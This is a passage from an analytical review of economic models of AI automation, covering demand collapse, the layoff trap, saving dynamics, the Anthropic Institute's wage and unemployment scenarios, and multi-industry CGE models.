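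Imas argues that the labour share would have to collapse before output shrank. But how far it would have to fall depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. With baseline consumption of 40, output drops below 100 if the labour share falls below 57 percent. A fall from 56 to 46 percent, as in the Citrini scenario, would reduce output by about 15 percent if baseline consumption did not change. So if the rest of the model were right, an ordinary shift of income from workers to owners would be enough to cause a recession.

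The baseline is also hard to reconcile with the story. After automation, workers earn only 2.6 of the 52.3, but households still buy 40 units regardless of income. If workers buy most of those units, someone must be lending or giving them the money. If the owners buy all of them, they spend nearly all their income, which is odd if they already have everything they want.

### How much is enough?

The case for satiation comes from a post by the economist Luis Garicano about artificial light. In 1800, lighting a home cost a day's wage, and by the 1990s the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000. People did not use 40,000 times as much light, so as it got cheaper, it became a trivial part of the economy.

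But a reader who looked up the figures replied to Imas that each person does use about 13,000 times as much light. If so, real spending on light fell by about two-thirds, a large fall but hardly a collapse given how cheap light became. More importantly, people spent the savings on other things. When people have enough of one product, demand only moves elsewhere. Total demand collapses only if the people with money no longer want more of anything, including bigger houses, better doctors and personal service.

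Imas accepts this objection and lists air conditioning, foreign travel and video games as things that earlier generations never thought to want. AI might add new ones, such as treatments that extend life, and rich people would probably buy those even if they already had enough of everything else.

### Saving that nobody borrows

Even sated owners would not necessarily cause a slump, because they could invest what they didn't consume. The model above excludes this possibility by setting investment to zero. Imas then relaxes that assumption and starts investment at 15 percent of output. If output is 100 and the average propensity is 0.62, baseline consumption must now be 23, since 23 + 62 + 15 = 100.

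After automation, households would buy only 46.5 out of 100 units, so investment would have to jump from 15 to 53.5 to keep output unchanged. If firms instead continue to invest 15 percent of whatever they sell, output falls to

23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) = 37.4

which matches the figure of about 37 that Imas reports. The economy does worse than in the version without investment, because weak sales discourage investment and less investment weakens sales further.

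Lower interest rates should interrupt this spiral. The natural rate of interest is the real rate at which total spending is just enough to keep the economy at full employment, and it falls when people want to save more. But central banks cannot cut rates far below zero, since savers would rather hold cash. If the natural rate is below that floor, the central bank cannot cut rates enough to restore full employment. Imas's claim that ordinary monetary policy would not help, because the problem is workers' missing income, is true only at the floor. Above it, the same automation could lead to an investment boom if the central bank cut rates far enough.

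Whether job losses reduce total spending therefore depends on what else there is to invest in. If machines can do nearly all work, a new machine might earn a great deal, and firms would want to borrow heavily to build more. Scenarios of very fast growth assume this. An author who adds a demand collapse to such a scenario has to explain why owners leave their savings idle despite the high returns.

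Imas concludes that AI probably will not make the economy shrink. In the model, that happens only if automation is extreme, owners have little more they want to buy, firms find nothing worth investing in, and governments do not intervene. Imas finds each condition conceivable but the combination too extreme, though weaker demand could still push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. This seems a fair judgement about a lasting collapse, but a recession of a year or two requires much less, because investors only have to be frightened for a while.

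### Why firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, models firms whose customers include their own industry's workers. When one firm dismisses workers, its rivals bear most of the lost sales. Economists call this cost to others a demand externality. The argument does not require consumers to be sated.

Suppose a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, so automating a task saves 0.7. The dismissed worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay from another job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other 70 percent on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by 0.35. If the industry has seven equal firms, the one that automates loses 0.05 of those sales and its six rivals together lose 0.30.

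Automation also has an integration cost, which rises as a firm automates more of its tasks. If the extra cost of the next task equals the share already automated, then

- each firm, acting alone, automates 0.7 − 0.05 = 65 percent of its tasks
- all seven, acting together to maximise profit, would automate 0.7 − 0.35 = 35 percent.

Each firm's profit per task is 0.016 higher at 65 percent than with no automation, and it would be 0.061 higher at 35 percent. Owners and workers are therefore both worse off than they would be under an agreement, but in this example the owners still gain from AI.

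Automation can also leave the firms themselves worse off, especially when AI is only slightly cheaper than workers. If AI costs 0.7 per task and a worker costs 1, the saving is 0.3, which is less than the 0.35 in lost sales. The firms as a group would do best not to automate at all, yet each would automate a quarter of its tasks.

The bad outcome requires that dismissed workers do not fully recover their income, that several firms share the market, and that a firm saves more by automating than it loses from its own share of the lost sales. If dismissed workers moved to better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little. These conditions are most plausible in "a transitioning economy", as the paper's abstract puts it in a passage quoted in Unpopular Front's *marx keynes and ai*. They are harder to defend once workers have had a decade to retrain.

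Falling wages correct part of the problem. As dismissed workers compete for jobs, pay drops and replacing the remaining workers saves less. If the wage fell to 0.6 with AI still at 0.3, each firm would automate 27 percent of its tasks instead of 65, and the joint optimum would be 9 percent. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 18, but it wouldn't close, because each firm would still ignore six-sevenths of the lost sales. If wages fell all the way to the cost of AI, firms would stop automating because replacing workers would save nothing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales the firm's rivals lose, or 0.30 in the original example.

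In the model's basic version, AI produces exactly as much per task as a worker, so automation doesn't change the quantity of goods. Spending in dollars falls, and the price falls with it. The model therefore supports a scenario in which revenues and profits shrink, but not one in which real output shrinks, unless the scenario's author adds something that stops prices from falling.

The model's other limitation is that it covers a single industry. When a firm in the example automates a task, the wage of 1 becomes income for others, with 0.7 going to the firm and 0.3 to the AI supplier. If the recipients spent 35 percent of that income on the industry's products, they would replace all the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider owners who spend part of their gains, and find that this narrows the gap. They also argue that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, since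 dismissed workers buy less from all of them. But owners and AI suppliers also buy from all of them, so anyone writing an economy-wide scenario still has to show that total spending falls.

The theory can be tested. Cheaper production should normally raise profits, so mass layoffs together with falling profits across an industry would be evidence for the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs on the necessary scale had not happened when they wrote.

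### Two possible outcomes from the same technology

In the layoff trap, a firm automates regardless of what its rivals do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes firms whose best choice depends on what the others choose. The title refers to the "big push", an older theory of development in which factories become profitable only when many open at once, because each factory's workers buy the others' products.

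The firms are law offices, design studios and similar businesses in one region. All of them use AI, but some keep a full team of specialists while others let AI take over much of the team's work. A full team is a fixed cost, but it lets the firm keep more of each dollar of sales because AI fees rise with the amount of work. So firms prefer to keep a full team when they have many clients and to rely more on AI when they have few.

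A firm's choice whether to automate affects everyone else because specialists spend their wages locally, while AI fees go to a supplier outside the region. Suppose clients elsewhere spend 100 on the region's services, residents spend half their wages on those services, and the firms' owners live elsewhere. Payroll is 100 with full teams and 45 with automation. AI fees are 10 percent of sales at a firm with a full team and 50 percent at an automated firm.

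| | All firms keep their teams | All firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 100 | 45 |
| Sales | 100 + 50 = 150 | 100 + 22.5 = 122.5 |
| Sales after AI fees | 135 | 61.25 |
| Profit | 35 | 16.25 |
| Profit of one firm that does the opposite | 30 | 10.25 |

Both outcomes are self-sustaining because a firm that switches alone earns less. When all firms have teams, one that automates earns 30 instead of 35. When all have automated, one that rebuilds its team earns 10.25 instead of 16.25, even though every firm would be better off if they all rebuilt together.

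For two stable outcomes to exist, the extra margin from a team must exceed the payroll it costs in the large market, but not in the small one:

extra margin × sales when all automate < payroll saved < extra margin × sales when all keep teams

In the example the extra margin is 40 percent of sales, so two outcomes exist only if the payroll saved is between 49 and 60. Because sales when all firms automate also depend on how much payroll they cut, this means cuts of between 50 and 60 percent. With smaller cuts every firm keeps a team, and with larger ones every firm automates. The range is much narrower if AI fees differ less between the two kinds of firm. With an extra margin of 10 percent, two outcomes would exist only if automation cut payroll by between 14.3 and 15 percent.

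Lower wages make it cheaper to rebuild a team, but they also reduce what residents spend. Banerjee and Wang find that flexible wages narrow the range in which two outcomes are possible but may not eliminate it. If residents own the firms, the payroll savings stay in the region, but the AI fees still leave it. Under some conditions, local ownership widens the range.

Expectations then matter as well as technology. Firms reorganise at different times, and each has to guess market conditions until its next chance to change. From the same starting point, they may all automate because they expect sales to shrink, or all rebuild teams because they expect sales to grow. If firms looked only at current profits, the tipping point in the example would come when about 55 percent of them had teams. Better AI can raise the tipping point above the current share of firms with teams, and firms then keep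 automating even if the AI stops improving.

The model depends on money leaving the region. This is a serious problem for a scenario about the whole United States, because the leading AI suppliers are American and their revenue is mostly American income. The region also has no interest rate of its own to cut, and automation doesn't make services cheaper for its residents. Local firms charge just enough to match a generic AI service, so quality-adjusted prices stay the same however many firms automate. The model suits a city that buys AI from elsewhere. At national scale, an author would need another reason why the AI suppliers' income does not return as spending.

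### When people save too little

An economy can also shrink because people save too little. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which automation gradually destroys the saving that pays for new capital.

The economy produces corn and prayers. Making corn requires machinery and computer code, while prayers stand for any service that only people can provide. Some workers write code and others provide prayers. Everyone works when young, saves part of their wages, and lives on those savings when old. The savings of the young are the only source of new machinery.

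Then code starts to last longer. At first this raises programmers' wages, because their work will stay useful for years. They save more, and the economy grows. But old code accumulates and competes with new code. Once a chess program beats every human player, nobody pays to improve it. Programmers switch to providing prayers and push down pay there too. Young people on lower wages save less, so the next generation has less machinery to work with, which lowers wages again.

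In one simulation of what Benzell and colleagues call "immiserating growth", national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its original level. In the long run, the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent, wages fall by 25 percent, and people's welfare drops by 16.5 percent, even though the economy has more useful code than ever.

The result depends on how much young people save. The simulation sets their propensity to save at 0.2, and with 0.85 the same technology raises welfare permanently. The result also depends on people saving only for their own old age. If they planned for all their descendants, they would save more to take advantage of the high return on scarce machinery. The first generation does benefit, so nobody is behaving irrationally, but later generations are worse off.

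The mechanism in *Robots Are Us* is almost the opposite of the one in Imas's own model, where income goes to owners who save too much and nobody borrows from them. In *Robots Are Us*, income goes to older people who spend it, leaving too little to replace the machinery. Anyone using both mechanisms in a scenario has to specify when each applies, since the same owners cannot save nearly everything and spend nearly everything at once. Each period in *Robots Are Us* also lasts 30 to 40 years, so the model does not support predictions of a crash within two years, and governments would have decades to respond.

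### A formal model of "Ghost GDP"

Noah Smith complained on Noahpinion that the Citrini memo had no explicit model. Within weeks, the March 2026 version of a paper by Meng and Chen (2026), now titled *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, provided one. It tries to define "Ghost GDP" precisely. In the model, income moves from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who spend little, so money changes hands less often.

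The model makes the velocity of money proportional to the share of output that households consume, plus any government transfers. But velocity counts all output, including investment, so it need not fall if owners invest what they don't consume. Meng and Chen cite a 36 percent fall in American velocity since 1997 as consistent with their theory. Consumption has not fallen by nearly that much relative to output since then, so most of the fall must have another cause.

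Meng and Chen's spending assumptions also exaggerate the effect. They assume that workers spend 85 percent of their income. Their equations require the percentages for workers and owners to add up to 100, so owners spend only 15 percent. Meng and Chen acknowledge that published estimates for owners are 30 to 40 percent. If the labour share fell from 56 to 46 percent, consumption would drop by 7 percent of output under their assumptions, but by 5 percent if owners spent 35 percent of their income.

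The March version is more careful about prices than the memo was. It says falling prices could realistically prevent the crisis, but are less likely to if firms keep their savings as profit, households spend mainly on things AI doesn't make cheaper, such as housing and health care, or debts are fixed in dollars. A scenario could state whether it assumes each of these conditions, and a reader could check them.

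Meng and Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different assumptions. In the median run, new kinds of work absorbed the displaced workers and no crisis followed. In about 14 percent of runs, demand fell short by more than 30 percent. The same equations can therefore produce either outcome. The 14 percent figure isn't the probability of a crisis, because it depends on which assumptions they included and how often they drew each one.

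In the version of 1 December 2026, which has a new title, Meng and Chen instead ask whether studies that find no clear loss of jobs from AI can rule out a large one. The abstract no longer mentions Ghost GDP, velocity or a collapse in demand. As a benchmark, they calculate how far employment would fall if every hour that workers reported saving with AI became an hour less of employment. In their version of one well-known comparison, the benchmark is 0.36 and the data allow an effect of up to 0.39, so the data cannot rule out a loss as large as the benchmark. This weakens any claim that AI has been shown to leave employment unchanged. But it is evidence about only the first step of a demand collapse, and total spending need not fall even if those hours of work are lost.

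### What a demand-collapse scenario has to state

A national scenario in which automation reduces total spending is consistent only if its author can fill in the following:

- Which quantity falls. Spending in dollars can drop while output stays the same, provided prices drop too. A fall in real output needs a further explanation.
- Who receives the income that workers lose, including the AI suppliers, and how much of it they spend. If they spend as much as the workers did, demand does not fall.
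- Why nobody borrows the extra saving. Interest rates may have reached their floor, investment may look unprofitable, or lenders may be afraid to lend. The explanation must also fit what the scenario says about AI investment.
- How far consumer prices fall, and why people don't buy enough extra goods to make up for lost sales. The author can appeal to satiation, high profit margins or heavy debts, but each of these needs a plausible size.
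- Why dismissed workers do not find other work, at what wage they would, and how long this lasts.
- Where money goes if it leaves the economy in the scenario, and why it does not come back as exports or loans.
- Why firms and households expect the bad outcome, if the same technology could also support a good one.
- What the central bank and the government do, and why it isn't enough.

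## How wages and the return on capital adjust

Machines can take over much of an economy's office work only if someone builds them. When their supply falls behind demand, the price of using them rises, and their owners collect part of the gain that could have gone to workers as wages. A scenario that covers layoffs and profits but not this price leaves out an adjustment that can determine whether wages rise or fall.

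Wages and the return on capital adjust in the model behind the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues use a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks and the cheaper of labour and capital does each one. The model runs from 2024 to the start of 2030. Most of its results are differences from a path without AI, on which US output grows by 2 percent a year.

### Five inputs

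A scenario in this model is mainly a set of five numbers.

| Input | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of uses in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

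A gain of 0.45 means that the cost of doing the task once, such as reviewing one contract, falls by 36 percent. Where AI does not replace the worker, it makes the worker more productive by the same factor.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI affecting 14 percent of tasks and firms using it 10 percent of the time, so that it does 1.4 percent of the economy's work. The 14 percent figure comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work. The 10 percent figure is a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys, in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, though most of them for only a few tasks. The values for 2030 are assumptions, under which AI does 4, 12 or 30 percent of the economy's work, depending on the scenario.

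Firms give each task to the cheaper of labour and capital. If AI cuts the cost of a task by 36 percent, a firm would return it to a worker only if the rental rate of capital rose by 57 percent relative to the wage. In the substantial scenario, it rises by less than 5 percent. So these scenarios never reach the limit on automation that Flight proposed in his reply to Citrini, in which computing becomes so expensive that firms go back to human workers. But the model could not represent a shortage of chips, because it has only one kind of capital, which covers chips, offices and lorries.

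### Who gets the gain

When firms compete, prices fall to the level of costs, and everything a firm earns goes to its workers or to the owners of its capital. A gain in productivity must therefore raise the wage, the rental rate, or both. Korinek and colleagues express this in a factor-price equation:

labour share × change in wage + capital share × change in rental rate ≈ labour share × tasks affected × use × gain

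The right-hand side is the rise in productivity. Without AI, the labour share is 0.6 and the capital share 0.4. Changes are in logarithms, so small ones are close to percentage changes.

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, firms use it 40 percent of the time, and the gain is 0.45. Productivity therefore rises by

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. What happens to the wage depends on the supply of capital. If capital is so plentiful that the rental rate stays the same, as in a small country that can borrow any amount abroad at the going rate, workers get the whole gain. The wage then rises by 0.032 ÷ 0.6 = 0.054, or 5.5 percent.

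Capital is scarcer in the baseline. Its supply has an elasticity of 3, so the stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the rental rate. Demand for machines raises the rental rate by 4.6 percent, and capital's part of the gain is 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018, more than half of the total. The equation then gives a wage increase of about 2.4 percent. The model's exact solution is 1.9 percent, because the equation is an approximation that overstates large gains. With the same technology and adoption, scarcer capital reduces the wage increase by about two-thirds.

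The equation also provides a quick test for scenarios written in prose. If AI makes an economy more productive, wages and the return on capital cannot both fall while firms compete and capacity is fully used. A scenario in which both fall must include monopoly profits or a recession.

### When wages fall

The wage falls below its path without AI if capital's part is larger than the whole gain:

capital share × rise in rental rate > rise in productivity

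This is most likely when AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. When a firm automates a task, the entire wage bill for that task goes to capital, even if the firm saves only a little. The firm needs as much new capital as it would if the saving were large, but there is less gain to share. Economists call automation with such small savings "so-so automation". Suppose the gain in the substantial scenario were 0.1 instead of 0.45, so that AI cut the cost of a task by about 10 percent. In the model, the wage at full employment would then fall by about 2 percent.

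The other danger is that capital accumulates slowly. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. Otherwise, their path depends heavily on how fast the capital stock grows.

In the same full-employment equations, the average wage falls if the elasticity of capital supply is below about 1.7 in the substantial scenario, or about 2 in the extreme one. The baseline of 3 is above both thresholds, but not by a wide margin, and it is a judgement. Korinek and colleagues set it at half of a long-run estimate by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, and acknowledge that it is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose a high value because much of the new capital would be computing equipment,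 which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. That assumption is reasonable for chips, but less so for power stations.

### Two groups of workers

The discussion so far has assumed a single wage, but the full model divides workers into two groups. The first group works in cognitive occupations and consists of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. It makes up 62 percent of employment, and only its tasks are exposed to AI. The second group includes builders, drivers, cooks and care assistants.

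The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so some workers have to move to the other group, as in the earlier example of paperwork and care. AI has not changed the work in that group, but demand for it is higher in a richer economy. Employers there want more workers when the wage is lower.

In the model, workers can move only by losing or leaving a job and searching for another. Cognitive workers search less effectively outside their own group, and Korinek and colleagues estimate how much less from past job changes. Of the unemployed cognitive workers who found a job between 2010 and 2019, 19 percent found it in the other group, or odds of 0.23 to 1. In the opposite direction, the share was 11 percent, or odds of 0.12 to 1. Multiplying the two odds cancels out the difference in how fast the groups hire, and the square root of the product is 0.17. An hour of searching outside one's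 own group is therefore 17 percent as effective as an hour inside it.

The modest scenario keeps this figure, but the substantial one lowers it to 8 percent and the extreme one to 4 percent, on the grounds that moving is harder when many people try at once. Managers and professionals changed groups much less often than sales and office staff, which gives some support for a lower figure, but 4 percent is an assumption about a situation that has never occurred.

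Wages adjust slowly too. Each year, the cognitive wage closes half the gap to the level at which every cognitive worker would have a job. Until it gets there, firms employ fewer people than want to work and lay off the rest. The evidence on this speed is mixed. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests slower adjustment, but the pay of new hires follows productivity closely.

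The model understates how much workers lose when they change occupation, because in it a former manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. In studies of real layoffs, displaced workers who found new jobs lost 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and those who changed occupation lost the most.

### The three scenarios in 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
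|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wage, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Net return on capital | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
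| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Their share of income falls from about 60 percent to 45.2 percent, but the economy is 32.4 percent larger. All of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. The average wage among people with jobs still rises by 9.7 percent, but about 8 percent fewer people are employed.

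Within the workforce, cognitive occupations lose 31 percent of their total pay, and the other occupations gain nearly the same amount. The economy's gain is almost three times the cognitive workers' loss. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring their income would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, about what Social Security and Medicare cost together. They add that compensation on this scale has no precedent.

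Even in the milder substantial scenario, the labour share falls by four percentage points in about four years. The American labour share fell by slightly more than that over the four decades after 1980.

Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the quiet labour market of 2026 is consistent with any of them, including the extreme one.

### Where the capital comes from

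Korinek and colleagues reran the two larger scenarios with different elasticities of capital supply.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 (baseline) | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Substantial: average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Extreme: GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Extreme: average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
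| Extreme: net return on capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Extreme: capital stock | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |

GDP rises in every column, but the average wage rises in some and falls in others. In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises 9.7 percent, but it falls 9.2 percent if capital is harder to obtain. Quoting only the rise leaves out how much the result depends on the availability of capital.

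The capital increases in the last row deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Without AI, the model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output, so a 56 percent increase equals nearly two years of output. The economy would have to build almost all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, which would take more than half of a normal year's output every year, on top of the roughly 24 percent that ordinary replacement and growth require. Americans would have to give up more than half of their private and public consumption, or foreigners would have to supply much of the capital. Even the substantial scenario needs extra investment of about 14 percent of output a year, whereas all AI investment was about 2 percent of output in early 2026.

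This doesn't make the scenarios contradictory, because the model doesn't fix how output divides between consumption and investment, and it allows for foreign finance. But the extreme scenario needs a further assumption about who would lend so much so quickly when the net return has risen by less than two percentage points.

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimates that the quality-adjusted price of AI chips fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024. If that decline continued, a given amount of computing would cost far less to install than the calculation above implies. Buildings and power lines don't get cheaper nearly as fast, though.

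### Lower pay or fewer jobs

The speed of wage adjustment matters just as much for unemployment. These are the results for the extreme scenario:

| Share of the wage gap left after a year | 0% | 50% (baseline) | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |
| Cognitive wage | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Other wage | +70.1% | +33.6% | +25.8% | +21.1% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |

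If wages adjust at once, there is no extra unemployment, but the cognitive wage falls by 42 percent. The drop is so large because, with an elasticity of 0.5, the wage has to fall by about 2 percent for employers to hire 1 percent more cognitive workers.

The 11.9 percent unemployment rate therefore depends as much on the closure chosen for wages as on AI. Combining the unemployment rate from one column with the wage from another describes an economy that the model does not produce. The choice matters less in the substantial scenario, where slowing wage adjustment from the baseline to the stickiest case raises unemployment only from 4.6 to 5.2 percent.

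### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to see which scenario ordinary people have in mind. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also asked how widely people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

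The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. The median respondent also expected AI to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, half of its use to be automation, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a new kind of job.

The researchers then ran the model on each respondent's answers. The median results were GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario. But the answers varied widely. The middle half implied GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent, and about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

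The figure of 8 percent more GDP comes from the model, which uses the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey left out, including the supply of capital. The survey had no question about GDP, so it would be wrong to report the figure as what Americans expect. The results cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030.

The conversion from eight tasks to a share of the economy is also fragile. By that method, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be capable of 71 percent of knowledge work. When asked about their own jobs, these workers gave a median answer of 27 percent of their hours. Using that answer instead would mean that AI affects about 17 percent of all tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

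### The extreme scenario and Citrini's

The extreme scenario ends with a labour share of 45 percent and unemployment of 11.9 percent, close to two of the most alarming figures in Citrini's scenario, 46 percent and 10.2 percent. But output in the extreme scenario is growing by 15 percent a year, while Citrini's economy is in recession.

The two scenarios also differ over the pay of manual and service workers. In Citrini's story, former professionals crowd into driving and similar work and push down pay. In the extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive occupations rises by a third, because a booming economy raises demand for this work and few office workers switch to it. Both accounts are possible, but each depends on how easily people change occupation. If professionals can become drivers quickly enough to depress drivers' pay, fewer professionals should be unemployed, unless spending has fallen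 as well.

The model cannot show whether demand would fall. Korinek and colleagues state that it "cannot generate the negative feedback in which disruption depresses demand". It assumes that buyers always purchase everything the economy can produce, so total spending never falls short when income moves from workers to owners. It also leaves out business cycles and financial crises. Because these assumptions rule out Citrini's recession, the model's results are not evidence against it.

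The extreme scenario makes it harder to explain why nobody would borrow the owners' savings, since the economy would need additional capital worth nearly two years of output. The return on capital rises in the model, whereas bond yields fall in Citrini's scenario. These are different interest rates, but a lasting rise in both during rapid automation would suggest the boom, while a fall in both would suggest weak demand.

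### Estimates from the Cleveland Fed

Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, a figure they took from earlier research. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate an elasticity of 0.89 from American data, but theirs measures substitution between AI capital and a bundle of college-educated labour and ordinary equipment, so it does not show that 0.5 is too low. It also does not test Korinek and colleagues' assumption that AI and people are perfect substitutes within any task that AI can do.

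An elasticity below 1 means that AI and the bundle of skilled workers and their equipment are complements, so more AI capital makes the bundle more valuable. This result held up in all of the resampling tests. There is not yet a long data series for AI capital, so the estimation uses computers and peripherals instead. The estimate therefore describes how firms have used computing hardware so far, and AI agents that do a job from start to finish may be quite different.

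Luduvice and Pinheiro then use the estimates in a general-equilibrium model and compare its long-run state before and after two changes:

- If the price of AI capital halves, output rises by 1 percent, and the wage of college-educated workers goes from 1.82 to 1.85 times that of other workers.
- If AI's weight in production doubles, output falls by 1.9 percent, and the wage ratio drops to 1.73.

The effects are small because AI's estimated share of the income of the skilled part of production is only 2.4 percent. Output falls because production now relies more on a scarce input. Firms in the Anthropic Institute's model would avoid this, since they use capital for a task only where it is cheaper. A fall in output is therefore better interpreted as the effect of executives ordering staff to use AI before there is enough of it than as a forecast of voluntary adoption's effect.

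The two models differ on skilled workers' relative pay mostly because AI progress can mean two things. In the Cleveland model, cheaper AI hardware raises their relative pay by giving them better tools. When AI takes over a larger part of production, as in Cleveland's second experiment and the Anthropic Institute's automation scenarios, their relative pay falls. A scenario therefore has to specify whether AI is getting cheaper at what it already does or taking over new tasks.

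Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, also finds that better AI raises the return on capital, and that it lowers wages only if firms can substitute AI for labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. In the same model, longer lives lower the return because people save more for retirement. An ageing population could therefore hide some of the rise that AI causes.

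### Wages that rise and then fall

In the Anthropic Institute's baseline, the average wage is higher in each successive scenario. In a Brookings working paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) find that wages can instead rise for a while and then fall as automation continues.

Their model has a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, which covers any work that people could do remotely. Surgeons and classroom teachers are in the physical sector, even though their jobs involve a lot of thinking. The outputs of the two sectors are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. Tasks within the intelligence sector substitute easily for one another, with an elasticity of 2.2, whereas the Anthropic Institute's model uses 0.5 for tasks throughout the economy.

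As AI takes over intelligence tasks, people move into physical work. Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, describes two opposing effects on their pay. More intelligence output makes physical work more valuable, but the newcomers crowd the physical sector and push wages down. With the paper's baseline elasticities, the result is

change in wage = (change in output − change in physical workforce) ÷ 0.6

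with all changes in percent. If a step of automation raises output by 3 percent and the physical workforce by 2 percent, the wage rises by 1.7 percent. If a later step raises output by 2 percent and the physical workforce by 4 percent, the wage falls by 3.3 percent.

Wages start to fall in the baseline when AI has automated about 37 percent of intelligence tasks, according to Briefly's *AI pay gains could peak soon, but a Penn professor sees a way out*, a summary of an interview with Marinescu. Kording and Marinescu suggest that the economy had reached about 14 percent by 2018, but this is a rough guess, since they attribute the whole decline in routine office jobs since the 1980s to computers.

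AI automates about 43 percent of cognitive work in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. If the scenario and the Brookings baseline define such work in roughly the same way, wages should already be past their peak. Yet the average wage in the scenario is 9.7 percent higher than without AI. Capital probably explains much of the difference. The Brookings baseline holds both AI and physical capital fixed while automation spreads, whereas the extreme scenario adds 56 percent to the capital stock. When Korinek and colleagues made capital scarcer in their model, the average wage fell there too.

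The Brookings results change in the same way when AI capital grows. If it doubles every six months, wages keep rising until some time after AI has replaced everyone in intelligence work. They then level off because physical output becomes the bottleneck and more AI adds almost nothing. Kording and Marinescu therefore recommend investing in physical capital, which would make the people who move into physical work more productive.

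Their model also provides a test that can be applied without knowing how much AI has automated. Under its assumptions, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs is shrinking. A scenario in which AI cuts pay across the economy while the share of workers in these jobs holds steady would need an explanation other than automation, such as employers gaining more power to set wages.

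## How prices and jobs adjust across industries

The Anthropic Institute's model has two groups of workers, and Kording and Marinescu's has two sectors, so neither can show whether AI would move people from banks to hospitals or mines. Economists usually study such questions with computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, which cover dozens of industries that buy from one another. Finance and trade ministries in many countries use these models, and several teams have now adapted them to AI.

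### From a table of purchases to a set of prices

A CGE model starts from an input-output table, which lists how much each industry buys from every other industry, pays for labour and capital, and sells to households, investors, governments and foreigners. *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) uses Australian data for 2019 and first projects them to 2050 without generative AI.

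The table only shows what people bought at one set of prices. The modeller therefore adds production functions, which describe how firms combine inputs, and demand functions, which describe how buyers respond to prices and income. In the Australian model, each industry needs ordinary materials in fixed proportion to its output, so a bakery can't use less flour per loaf when flour becomes more expensive. But households switch between products with an elasticity of substitution of 0.9, and all buyers switch between Australian and imported versions of a product with an elasticity of 2. The modeller sets the remaining numbers so that the equations reproduce the original table when nothing changes.

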